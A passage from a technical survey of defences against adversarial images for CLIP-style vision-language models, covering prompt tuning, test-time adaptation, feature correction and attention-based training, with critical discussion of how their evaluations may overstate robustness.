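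APT corrects this by attacking the current prompt in training and the final prompt in testing. Li and colleagues found that APT did little for an ordinary CLIP encoder, so they applied it to TeCoA, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained adversarially on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255 under PGD-100, handwritten prompts on this encoder averaged 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust accuracy over 11 datasets. Sixteen learned vectors shared by all classes, trained on 16 shots, raised these averages to 51.1% and 20.2%. Giving each class its own vectors and using nearly all the training data raised them to 59.4% and 27.0%.

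Even a single learned vector raised accuracy by 13 points and robustness by 8.5 points on average. The vector is hard to interpret, since the nearest word in CLIP's vocabulary was "wannabe" for flowers and "instyle" for pets.

In the same experiments, Li and colleagues also dropped the text encoder and trained a linear layer on the attacked image features. This comparison bears on the sceptic's view, mentioned earlier, that a trained text prompt is just a new classifier on the same encoder. With all the data at 4/255, the linear layer reached 27.5% robust accuracy, slightly more than APT's 27.0%, though its clean accuracy was lower at 54.9%. The text encoder therefore adds little robustness when data are plentiful, but it helps when they are scarce. With one image per class, the shared prompt reached 11.4% robust accuracy and the linear layer 8.5%. A prompt can also classify categories absent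 from training, since the user can append a new name, whereas a linear layer has no output for them.

FAP, from Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, does without a robust encoder by putting prompts into both encoders. It adds two learned vectors to the input of each of the first nine layers of the image encoder, and a learned linear map turns these into the text prompts. The training loss is

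ℓ(x, y) + λ · (cos(z, z′) + 1) · KL(p, p′)

Here z and p are the image features and class probabilities for the clean image, and z′ and p′ are those for the attacked one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the KL term rewards giving the same answers under attack. The cosine factor is more unusual because it makes the loss smaller when the clean and attacked features differ. Zhou and colleagues argue that forcing the features to be identical would hurt generalisation, and that only their match with the text needs to stay the same.

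FAP trained on 16 images per ImageNet class in 0.71 days on one GPU. An earlier method that used only visual prompts trained on all of ImageNet in 49.9 days and was about as robust on other datasets (25.2% against FAP's 25.1% at ε = 1/255). Under PGD-100 at the same ε, FAP raised robust accuracy on ImageNet itself to 22.9%, from 1.6% for unprotected CLIP.

### The price in clean accuracy

FAP's gain on ImageNet came with a drop in clean accuracy from 62.1% to 52.5%. Averaged over ImageNet and ten other datasets not used to train the prompts, clean accuracy fell from 61.9% to 47.8% while robust accuracy rose from 4.3% to 24.2%. This is a poor trade-off for someone who rarely faces attacks, because the model gets about one more clean image wrong in every seven.

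The weight λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In tests on the classes used in training, raising λ from 1 to 2.5 lowered clean accuracy from 71.95% to 68.44% and raised robustness from 36.31% to 41.38%. At λ = 3.5 both were lower than at 2.5, at 66.49% and 39.04%.

Li and colleagues compared prompts trained on attacked images with prompts trained on clean ones, both on the TeCoA encoder at ε = 4/255. Training on attacked images raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy on all 11 datasets, but the amounts varied widely. On satellite images, robustness rose 16.8 points and accuracy fell 4.4, while on car models robustness rose only 4.9 points and accuracy fell 7.9. Car models differ in small details, and a prompt may have to stop relying on many of them to become robust, as the toy prompt above did with the first feature, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

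### Robustness that stays with the training classes

A prompt can do well on the classes it was trained on and fail on others. The standard test splits a dataset's classes into two halves, trains on one half with 16 images per class, and tests on both. Under PGD-100 at 1/255, FAP's robust accuracy was 38.1% on the training classes and 21.9% on the new ones. Clean accuracy fell too, from 70.5% to 49.6%.

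*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a control showing that, in its setting, harder new classes do not explain such a gap. At ε = 4/255, the robust TeCoA encoder with a handwritten prompt had 14.6% robust accuracy on the training half of the classes and 16.1% on the new half, so the new classes were if anything slightly easier. Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) raised accuracy on the training half to 27.4% but lowered it on the new half to 11.0%.

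Chen and colleagues also tracked the error during training on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. As training went on, the error on attacked images fell or stayed level for the training classes but rose for new classes, and for the new classes the gap to the error on clean images widened. They call this robust generalisation overfitting and attribute it to shortcuts, which are features that happen to separate the training classes under attack but do not help with other classes.

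They illustrate this with two artificial features. The training classes have centres at (1.5, 3.0) and (−1.5, −3.0), so the second feature separates them twice as widely as the first. Adversarial training relies on the second feature because a wide gap is hard for an attacker to cross. The new classes reverse that feature, with centres at (1.5, −3.0) and (−1.5, 3.0), and the trained prompt misclassifies every attacked example. A prompt that relied on the first feature would have worked on both sets of classes. The example shows that this failure can occur, but real new classes need not reverse a feature, and APT's robust accuracy on them did not fall to zero.

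The next table gives results for training and new classes under PGD-100. Chen and colleagues measured those at 4/255. The two at 1/255 come from the papers on FAP and CLBP, a 2026 method discussed below, and use an ordinary CLIP encoder.

| Prompt | ε | Training classes, clean | Training classes, robust | New classes, clean | New classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, TeCoA encoder | 4/255 | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
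| APT | 4/255 | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| FAP | 4/255 | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| ADAPT, text only | 4/255 | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |
| ADAPT, both encoders | 4/255 | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% |
| FAP | 1/255 | 70.5% | 38.1% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| CLBP | 1/255 | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.5% | 54.9% |

### Tying the prompt to the original model

Most remedies add a regulariser that penalises the prompt for moving away from what CLIP knew before. CAPT, which Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, uses a frozen copy of CLIP as the reference. It puts prompts into both encoders and minimises

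ℓ(x, y) + λ · [(1 − α) · KL(p′, p) + α · KL(p′, p₀)]

where p′ and p are the tuned model's probabilities for the attacked and the clean image, and p₀ the frozen model's probabilities for the clean image. The first KL term, as in FAP, asks for the same answer with and without the attack. The second asks the tuned model to answer on the attacked image as the frozen model would on the clean one. The frozen model has not specialised in the training classes, so copying it should discourage shortcuts.

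The weight α is meant to reflect how reliable the frozen model is on each image. The paper gives α = exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ)), where ℓ₀ is the frozen model's error on the clean image and ℓ is the tuned model's. If the frozen model's error is 2 and the tuned model's is 1, α is 0.73, so the less reliable model gets more weight. This seems to be the reverse of what was intended, and a minus sign missing from the exponents would explain it.

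An ablation on car models, with 16 shots and no stated ε, separates the effects of the terms.

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error on attacked images only, as in APT | 44.4% | 36.7% |
| Error on clean images only | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean error and consistency with the tuned model | 73.9% | 33.2% |
| Clean error and consistency with the frozen model | 75.7% | 29.4% |
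| All three | 76.1% | 35.7% |

Training on clean images and training for consistency under attack together recover almost 32 points of clean accuracy but lose one point of robustness. Most of the recovered accuracy comes from including clean images, and the frozen model adds about two points to both clean accuracy and robustness.

Results on ImageNet depend strongly on the perturbation budget. With 16 shots at ε = 4/255, CAPT had 61.0% clean and 21.7% robust accuracy, against 40.8% and 12.2% for APT. At 1/255 it had 64.3% and 38.9%, against 58.0% and 40.8% for APT and 55.2% and 38.5% for handwritten prompts, so it improved clean accuracy but was only about as robust as handwritten prompts. The large gain at 4/255 needs confirmation, because Chen and colleagues measured only 43.3% clean and 13.9% robust accuracy at that budget for FAP, which also has prompts in both encoders, on half of ImageNet's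 classes.

Yang and colleagues separately tested the frozen reference on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renderings. With perturbations of 4/255, it added between 0.4 and 3 points of robust accuracy. These sets contain the same classes as the training data in a different style, so they test an easier kind of generalisation than new classes do.

Luo and colleagues' method, APD, trains a teacher alongside the defended model, which is the student. Both are ordinary CLIP models with prompts in both encoders. The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the attacked one. The student's loss is KL(S(x′), T(x)), the distance between its output S(x′) and the teacher's output T(x). The teacher minimises its own error plus 0.2 times the same distance, so it also learns to produce outputs the student can match. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities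 because they contain more information than a label, for instance that a picture of a wolf also looks like a husky. Earlier distillation methods relied on a robust teacher, which takes a lot of computation to train, but APD works with an ordinary one.

At ε = 1/255 under PGD-100, APD was on average 3.1 points more robust than FAP with ViT-B/16 and 3.6 points more robust with ViT-L/14. Each attack used the student's full output, including both sets of prompts. Luo and colleagues also tested transferred attacks and altered versions of ImageNet, but they did not evaluate APD on the split into training and new classes, so the gain may not carry over to new classes.

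ADAPT, Chen and colleagues' method, tries to collect the shortcuts somewhere else. Alongside the real prompt it trains a small pool of decoy prompts. A decoy with class vectors d minimises

ℓ(x + δ, y; d) + α · cos(d, h)

where h stands for the class vectors of the handwritten prompt. The decoy has to classify attacked images correctly while moving away from the ordinary meaning of the class names, which should push it towards shortcuts. The real prompt, with class vectors t, then minimises

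ℓ(x + δ, y; t) + β · ‖t − h‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, d̄)

The middle term keeps it near the handwritten prompt. The last term is smallest when the real prompt's average class vector t̄ is perpendicular to the decoy's average d̄. After training, the developer discards the decoys, so the finished model is no slower than APT.

On new classes at 4/255, ADAPT raised robust accuracy from APT's 11.0% to 15.7% and clean accuracy from 30.1% to 39.0%, with no loss on the training classes. Robust accuracy on new classes fell to 12.5% without the term that keeps the prompt near the handwritten one, and to 13.2% without the perpendicularity term.

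Yet 15.7% is still below the handwritten prompt's 16.1%. The version with prompts in both encoders reached 17.8%, but under AutoAttack, on ten datasets, it led the handwritten prompt by only 13.8% to 13.2%. ADAPT repairs most of the damage that adversarial tuning does to new classes, but adds very little protection of its own there.

Chen and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. They assume that image features split into a meaningful part and a shortcut part, and that the handwritten class vectors lie entirely in the meaningful part and separate the new classes by a margin γ. Let a be the largest distance between a trained class vector and its handwritten counterpart, b the largest shortcut component of any trained class vector, and B the largest possible shortcut component of an image. If γ > 2a + 2Bb, changes in the shortcut part cannot alter the model's answer. But the handwritten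 prompt has a = 0 and b = 0, so it satisfies this condition more easily than any trained prompt. The theorem explains how tuning can avoid harm on new classes, but gives no reason to expect it to help. It also does not cover attacks that change the meaningful part of the features.

### Two-way prompting

The highest figures come from CLBP, short for closed-loop bidirectional prompting, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. APT and FAP use the same prompt for every image. CLBP has two small trained networks that produce a new one each time:

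1. The text encoder computes class vectors from the template "a photo of a" and the class name. Liu and colleagues call these the semantic anchor.
2. One network turns the class vectors into visual prompts, and the image encoder processes the picture together with them.
3. The other network turns the resulting image features into a shift of the text prompt, which gives class vectors adapted to this picture.
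4. The new class vectors produce new visual prompts, and the image encoder runs again.

The model does this for 32 randomly altered copies, or views, of the image and averages the answers, giving more weight to views whose features agree with one another. The training loss combines the error on attacked images, a penalty whenever the correct class does not lead the runner-up by a set margin, and a KL term that keeps the answers on attacked images close to those on clean ones.

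Liu and colleagues trained CLBP on ImageNet and report 58.4% robust accuracy there under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255, compared with 22.3% for FAP. Clean accuracy was 66.0%, higher than the 59.7% of unprotected CLIP. On new classes, under PGD-100 at the same budget, they report 54.9%, compared with 21.9% for FAP. If these figures held up, CLBP would have more than doubled FAP's robust accuracy and avoided the usual loss of clean accuracy.

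They hold up only if the attack went through the whole defence. Liu and colleagues state that it did, and they show that every step of the defence has a usable gradient. But that gradient is computed for one random draw of 32 views, and the model may classify the finished image with a different draw. A perturbation fitted to one draw can therefore fail on another even if the model isn't robust. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several draws at each attack step, a method called expectation over transformation. Liu and colleagues also ran this attack, on Caltech101 and on DTD, a dataset of textures. The table compares the results for models trained on 16 shots, all with 100 attack steps at ε = 1/255.

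| Defence and attack | Caltech101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|
| FAP, standard attack | 67.3% | 31.3% |
| CLBP, standard attack | 92.0% | 57.6% |
| CLBP, one draw of views per step | 68.6% | 22.9% |
| CLBP, average of four draws per step | 60.4% | 19.3% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, CLBP is less robust than FAP on both datasets. The comparison is fair to CLBP because FAP uses no random views, so averaging over draws would not change the attack on it. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden gradients do not explain CLBP's advantage, since it still beats R-TPT under the same attack. But R-TPT also uses random views, so this result shows only that hidden gradients affect R-TPT as well.

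The drop from 57.6% to 22.9% is particularly hard to explain. An attack with one draw per step should be the same as the standard attack if the standard attack went through the random views. The standard test may have computed all its steps on a single fixed set of views, which would make the perturbation overfit that set.

Other results in the paper suggest that the standard attack was weak. Repeating it from eight random starting points, instead of one, lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on pets. On DTD, AutoAttack at 1/255 left accuracy at 38.95%, exactly the same as ten steps of PGD did for the model trained on ImageNet. A stronger attack would normally find at least a few more errors.

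Liu and colleagues did not report the averaged attack for ImageNet, so the paper does not show how far the 58.4% would fall. The best guide is the same ImageNet-trained model's results on other datasets, where averaging over four draws lowered robust accuracy from 86.9% to 73.1% on Caltech101 and from 39.0% to 28.7% on DTD. Both lower figures are still above FAP's 66.1% and 16.5%, so this version may offer a real improvement, though a much smaller one than the main result suggests. Four draws are few for a defence with 32 random views, and an attacker who averaged over more might reduce accuracy further.

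Much of the measured robustness also seems to come from the views rather than the prompts. On DTD at ε = 4/255, the trained model scored 10.3% with one view, 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four, after which more views made no difference. On Caltech101 at 1/255, a version without the anchor or either network still scored 84.5%, compared with 92.0% for the full system. Averaging over random views is a defence applied at inference, and other methods use it without two-way prompting.

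The loop itself contributes little. Liu and colleagues found that feeding the refined text back into the image encoder moves the image features, which are vectors of length one, by only about two millionths. Accuracy on DTD rose from 38.5% to 54.5% after the first pass, but the shift in the text prompt must account for that, because the image features had hardly changed. In the ablation, closing the loop added 0.9 points of robust accuracy on each dataset.

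Their stability theorem depends on this insensitivity. Let q be the factor by which one pass through the loop can enlarge a difference in image features, and L the factor by which the image encoder can enlarge a change in pixels while the text stays fixed. The theorem bounds the effect of a perturbation δ on the final features by L/(1 − q) · ‖δ‖. They measured q at about 0.0001, so the bound is almost exactly L · ‖δ‖. This guarantees that the loop won't make an attack worse, but the theorem doesn't limit L, which measures how easily an attacker can move the encoder's features.

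## Adjusting prompts and features at the moment of use

Most of the prompts described so far stay fixed after training, and they apply shortcuts learned from the training classes to new ones. Test-time defences adapt to each image without changing CLIP's weights or needing labelled images from the task. Some re-tune the prompt on altered copies of the image, while others change the pixels or image features to undo the attack. Both approaches add computation for every image, including those that have not been attacked.

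### Re-tuning the prompt for each image

Test-time prompt tuning started as a way to raise accuracy on ordinary images. The original method, TPT, makes randomly cropped and flipped views of an image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and averages their class probabilities into p̄. It then adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. An average of 75% cat and 25% dog has an entropy of 0.56, and a step that moves it to 85% and 15% lowers this to 0.42. But if the attack still works on the chosen views, so that they favour dog, lowering the entropy makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

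Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) seems to be less accurate on attacked images than averaging predictions without tuning. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% accuracy for TPT under a PGD attack at ε = 1/255, averaged over eight datasets with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Averaging the predictions over augmented views of each image, with no tuning, gave 51.6%.

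Later methods therefore add other objectives. TAPT also compares the image's internal features with statistics collected in advance from ImageNet. Its successor, *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces TAPT's single prompt with a bank of five. For each image, TAME works as follows.

1. It makes 255 random crops and flips, which gives 256 views with the original.
2. A small routing network looks at the image's tokens and gives each of the five stored prompts a weight. Their weighted average is the prompt for this image.
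3. The model classifies every view, and TAME keeps the most confident tenth.
4. It computes the loss H(p̄) + ½·A + ½·C + M. A and C measure how far the mean and variance of the features in each layer lie from two sets of ImageNet statistics, one computed with an adversarially trained prompt and one with an ordinary prompt. M keeps the five prompts different from one another and all of them in use.
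5. One optimiser step changes the prompts and the router.
6. The model classifies the image with the new prompt, and TAME restores the stored prompts before the next image.

Wang and colleagues measured an extra 0.17 seconds per image on an H200 data-centre GPU. TAME averaged 51.6% accuracy over 11 datasets under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 48.1% for TAPT and 25.7% for the same prompt bank without the test-time step. At 4/255, TAME's average fell to 18.3%, or 28.8% with four optimiser steps.

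Most of the gain comes from matching the statistics. On ImageNet, the prompt bank alone scored 25.3%. Lowering entropy raised this to 30.5%, matching the statistics raised it to 57.6%, and doing both raised it to 61.7%. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since both the stored prompts and the reference statistics came from ImageNet.

The reset in the last step matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues let the prompts keep changing from image to image without resetting them, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.14%.

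R-TPT still lowers entropy, but for each view separately, and then gives more reliable views more weight in the final answer. RITA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, treats 64 views as one cloud of points and the several prompts for each class as another. It matches the two clouds so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport, and picks the class with the smallest total. RITA also keeps a cache of features from earlier images, labelled with the model's own guesses. TAME's collapse suggests some caution, because a run of attacked images might fill such a cache with errors.

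RITA took 1.76 seconds per image and R-TPT took 1.70. Their robust accuracies, 52.7% and 50.5%, were close to the 51.6% from plain averaging. Nearly all the measured protection in this experiment therefore came from using several views of the image, and very little came from re-tuning the prompt.

### Correcting the image or its features

The test-time counterattack (TTC) turns the attacker's own method against the attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that a little random noise moves the features of an attacked image less than those of a clean one. They call this false stability, and suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of feature space. With f for the image encoder, the counterattack looks for the change that moves the features as far as possible from where they are:

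max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

The procedure is short. Its objective pushes an image out of the bad region, on the assumption that the image will tend to land somewhere better, but does not steer it towards the right class.

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image, and divide the distance the features move by the length of the original feature vector.
2. If this ratio is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
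3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance.
4. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with weights proportional to 1, e² and e⁴. The last one gets 87% of the weight.
5. Classify the image with this average added.

A suspicious image needs about four forward and two backward passes through the image encoder, compared with one forward pass in ordinary CLIP. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, while random noise alone reached 3.9%. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%, but the loss was larger on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps instead of two. Average robust accuracy was then 20.6%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.0%.

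Self-calibrated consistency (SCC) gives the counterattack a direction. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, begin with a short TTC run and average the model's predictions over several views of the result. These predictions give a provisional answer ŷ and a blend t of the class vectors. SCC then changes the pixels to maximise

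cos(f(x + δ), t) − max over k ≠ ŷ of cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)

which pulls the features towards the blend and away from the strongest rival class. On the same 16 datasets and at the same budget, SCC scored 51.7% robust and 60.2% clean accuracy. Its weak point is the provisional answer, because if ŷ is wrong the correction pushes the image towards the wrong class.

Other methods correct the features rather than the pixels. They fit the definition of an architectural defence better than TTC, which its developers class as input purification. AOM averages the features of several noisy copies of the image into an anchor a, then replaces the original features f with f + 1.2(a − f), which moves them slightly past the anchor. DefendCLIP does this only for images that appear to have been attacked.

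*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the strength of the correction. It adds weak and then strong noise to the image, measures how far the features move each time, and computes r = (strong − weak)/weak. It then sets the scale of the noise used for the anchor, a, to 0.03 + 0.042r. With made-up distances of 0.2 and 0.3, r is 0.5 and the scale is 0.051. If an attacked image's features move by 0.1 and then 0.4, r is 3 and the scale is 0.156. The method moves the original features, f, to f + 2(a − f), which is twice the distance to the anchor. It does this only if the sum of r and a measure of how much the answer changes under mild distortion is at least 0.7. The whole process takes about 14 forward passes and no gradients.

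The table shows Malik and colleagues' results for the ViT-B/32 encoder under PGD-10, averaged over 12 datasets. SS-TPT is a recent method that re-tunes prompts.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| SS-TPT | 63.3% | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
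| DefendCLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

### Attacks that skip the defence

None of the attacks behind this table was computed against the full defended system. Malik and colleagues computed each perturbation on plain CLIP and passed the finished image to the defended system, and Zhu and colleagues did the same for their main results. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights but not the test-time step. A score of almost 60% at 16/255, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy, would be far better than anything adversarial training has achieved on CLIP if it held against attacks that did target the full system.

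This makes comparisons with adversarial training unequal. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained encoder TeCoA scored 26.5% and TTC scored 39.2%. But the attack on TeCoA used TeCoA's own weights, which contain its whole defence, while the attack on TTC did not take TTC's defence into account.

The results show that these attacks are far from the worst case. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can always use a perturbation of 1/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, yet ReACT-CLIP's measured accuracy rises from 58.5% to 61.0%. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so some go uncorrected. This is plausible, and it gives an informed attacker a reason to keep the perturbation small.

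Another warning sign in Wang and colleagues' results is that three test-time defences scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, a weaker attack. TAME scored 54.1% under AutoAttack and 51.6% under PGD, TAPT 53.8% and 48.1%, and R-TPT 51.4% and 48.9%. Without a test-time step, AutoAttack did more damage than PGD, lowering undefended CLIP's score from 4.5% to 0.1% and that of TAME's prompt bank from 25.7% to 10.8%. The likely reason is that a perturbation fitted closely to one model and one view survives cropping and re-tuning less well, a weakness that an attack aimed at the full system would not have.

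Zhu and colleagues ran an attack that took the augmented views into account. R-TPT's average score barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.6%, and RITA's rose from 52.7% to 53.4%. The results on individual datasets were less reassuring.

| Dataset | Undefended, static attack | Undefended, adaptive attack | RITA, static attack | RITA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10.8% | 30.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
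| Pets | 0.5% | 4.9% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Cars | 0.0% | 7.2% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| Flowers | 0.1% | 3.2% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| Aircraft | 0.0% | 0.2% | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| Textures | 2.4% | 2.4% | 44.7% | 37.6% |
| Satellite images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 23.8% |
| Human actions | 0.5% | 0.8% | 55.8% | 54.8% |

On textures, satellite images and human actions, the adaptive attack was about as strong as the static one against plain CLIP, and it lowered RITA's accuracy by 1 to 7 points. On cars and flowers, it was weaker against both plain CLIP and RITA. An attack spread over many views may naturally do less harm to the unaltered image, so the undefended scores alone don't prove that it was badly tuned. But an attacker would not choose the adaptive attack where it leaves RITA more accurate than the static one does. Using the stronger attack on each dataset lowers RITA's average accuracy to about 51%,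 and choosing the stronger one for each image would lower it further.

Xing and colleagues described an adaptive attack on TTC in an appendix but reported no scores for it. The attacker replaces the counterattack with a one-step approximation and runs PGD through the approximation and the model together. An easier attack may be possible. TTC leaves an image almost unchanged if noise moves its features by a ratio of 0.2 or more, so an attacker could search for misclassified images that meet this threshold. When Xing and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, the counterattack rarely started and robust accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.6%. It is not known whether an attacker could cause the same drop with perturbations of at most 1/255.

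CLBP, the two-way prompting method, gives the best indication of what a proper attack might do. It also classifies random views, and it lost much of its measured robustness once the attack averaged over several draws of those views.

### Label leakage

Oddly, AOM's accuracy in the table is higher on attacked images (55.9%) than on clean ones (50.6%).

A perturbation can carry information about the right answer, because the attacker computes it from the true label to push the features away from that class. A defence that reverses the push moves the features back towards the true class, and if it overshoots, it can correct a mistake the model made before any attack. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage and report that AOM's and DefendCLIP's own published evaluations did not correct for it.

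In an invented example with 100 images, plain CLIP classifies 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. With the defence on and no attack, the system gets 56 of the 60 and 2 of the 40 right, so clean accuracy is 58%. When a tester attacks all 100, the defence recovers the correct class for 48 of the 60. On the other 40, the attack pushes the features even farther from the true class, the defence moves them back past their starting point, and 14 end up in the right class. Robust accuracy is therefore 62%, four percentage points above clean accuracy.

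An attacker has no reason to alter an image that the model already gets wrong, so Malik and colleagues attack only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defence unchanged. In the example, this lowers the score to 48 + 2, or 50%, by removing the 12 points credited for answers that the attack itself had produced.

This correction is incomplete because it selects images by plain CLIP's answers rather than the defended system's. The 2 images that only the defended system gets right are never attacked. The defence also causes errors on 4 of the 60 images without any attack. An attacker could leave those 4 alone, but the tester may count them as rescued.

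AOM's results suggest that the second problem is large. They come from the corrected protocol, in which CLIP gets the same images wrong in the clean and attacked tests. The extra 5.3 points must therefore come almost entirely from images that CLIP had right. AOM's correction causes errors on many of these when they are clean and on fewer when they are attacked, presumably because the perturbation again indicates which way to correct. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of objects and animals, AOM scored 55.1% on clean images and 72.7% on attacked ones. A sound test would count an image as robust only if the defended system classifies it correctly both with and without the perturbation.

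### If the attacker does not know about the defence

Defenders reply that this may not matter in practice. Malik and colleagues argue that attackers can download CLIP but do not know what a particular user has added to it. This describes some real attacks well. Someone who spreads altered pictures on the web to fool whatever model may read them will probably compute them on a public encoder, so the static scores are a fair estimate for that attacker.

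Even so, an attacker who does not know about the defence can use a larger perturbation budget. In the table, raising the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 cut TTC from 32.4% to 5.5% and AOM from 55.9% to 13.3%, although the attack was still computed on plain CLIP. ReACT-CLIP is the only defence in the table that withstands the larger budget, and it is an improvement against attackers who do not know about the defence and use only standard attacks.

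These defences are also hard to keep secret. The code for TTC and ReACT-CLIP is public, and an attacker could prepare images that work against several known defences at once. Users cannot replace a known defence as easily as a leaked password. An attacker who can submit images and see the answers doesn't even need to know which defence is in use, because a search that keeps whatever works will adapt to it.

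The reply also weakens the case for the more elaborate methods. Against an attacker who knows nothing, averaging predictions over simple views performs almost as well. It scored 51.6%, compared with 52.7% for RITA. In Xing and colleagues' tests, using nine flipped and cropped views scored 33.3%, compared with 39.2% for TTC, with slightly better clean accuracy but less consistent results between runs. A developer who expects only such attackers can get most of the benefit without tuning or counterattack.

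## Recalibrating attention in vision-language models

Several research groups suspect that adversarial images work partly by shifting the model's attention to the background or the wrong object, which leads to a wrong answer. If so, a defence could correct the attention rather than the prompt or the final features.

Observing that attention shifts under attack is easier than showing that the shift causes the error, which requires an intervention such as running the model on an attacked image with the attention weights it computed for the clean one. If this restores the right answer, the shift caused the error; otherwise, the error came from corrupted features and the shift was a by-product. Attention would probably shift in either case, because the model computes queries and keys from the features, so corrupting the features also changes the attention weights.

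### The observed shift

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, compared heat maps of clean and attacked images. They score each image patch p against the text vector g(t) of the correct class,

A_p(x) = f_p(x) · g(t)

where f_p(x) is the image encoder's feature for that patch just before it forms the image vector. In their examples, maps that centre on an animal's head move to another object or to the background after an attack, or fade altogether. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (2026) reports that altering only the image also shifts the corresponding map over the words of the text.

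These maps show how well each patch's final feature matches the class name; they are not the softmax weights inside the attention layers. If an encoder averaged its patches to get the image vector, the average of the map would equal the class score, up to scaling, and a faded map for "cat" would only reflect a lower score for "cat". CLIP's transformer encoders take the image vector from a separate summary token, so the map and the score are less closely linked, but the token and the patches still pass through the same layers.

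The shift is also small on average. In an extended version of the work, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, measured how well the maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. With M equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the overlap is

Σ A·M / Σ (A + M − A·M)

For the original CLIP model, attacks lowered the attention map's score from 0.310 to 0.303 on a set of 50 ImageNet classes and from 0.291 to 0.283 on a set of 919, while PGD at ε = 1/255 cuts the same model's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.2% to 1.2%. The score could miss real shifts in attention, because a map that equals 1 everywhere scores 0.31 for any object that fills 31% of the picture. Still, these results give little reason to think that the striking examples are typical.

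### Training the map to stay in place

The 2024 method, TGA-ZSR, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to minimise

ℓ(x′, y) + α · ‖A(x′) − A₀(x)‖₂ + β · ‖A(x) − A₀(x)‖₂

Here x′ is the attacked image, A is the attention map of the encoder in training, and A₀ is the map of a frozen copy of the original. The α term pulls the attacked image's map towards the original model's map of the clean image. The β term keeps the clean image's map from drifting. Only the weights change, so by the test used earlier this is adversarial training with a regulariser, not an architectural defence. It is still the most direct attempt to use the hypothesis.

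The 2026 version, Comp-TGA, multiplies each value of the map by 1 − A_non, where A_non is the map for a sentence such as "This is not a photo of a dog". This is meant to remove background that the first map wrongly includes.

Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with two PGD steps at 1/255. They tested on 16 datasets, and the table shows the averages across them. PMG-AFT is an earlier method that keeps the outputs for attacked images close to the original model's. The adaptive attack on the two attention methods maximises both the error and the distance between the attention maps, so it targets what the defence protects. Attacks have a budget of 1/255 in every column except the last.

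| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | Adaptive attack | AutoAttack | PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 43.4% | 28.8% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 29.8% | 30.8% | 19.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 11.5% |
| Comp-TGA | 55.4% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 31.4% | 15.2% |

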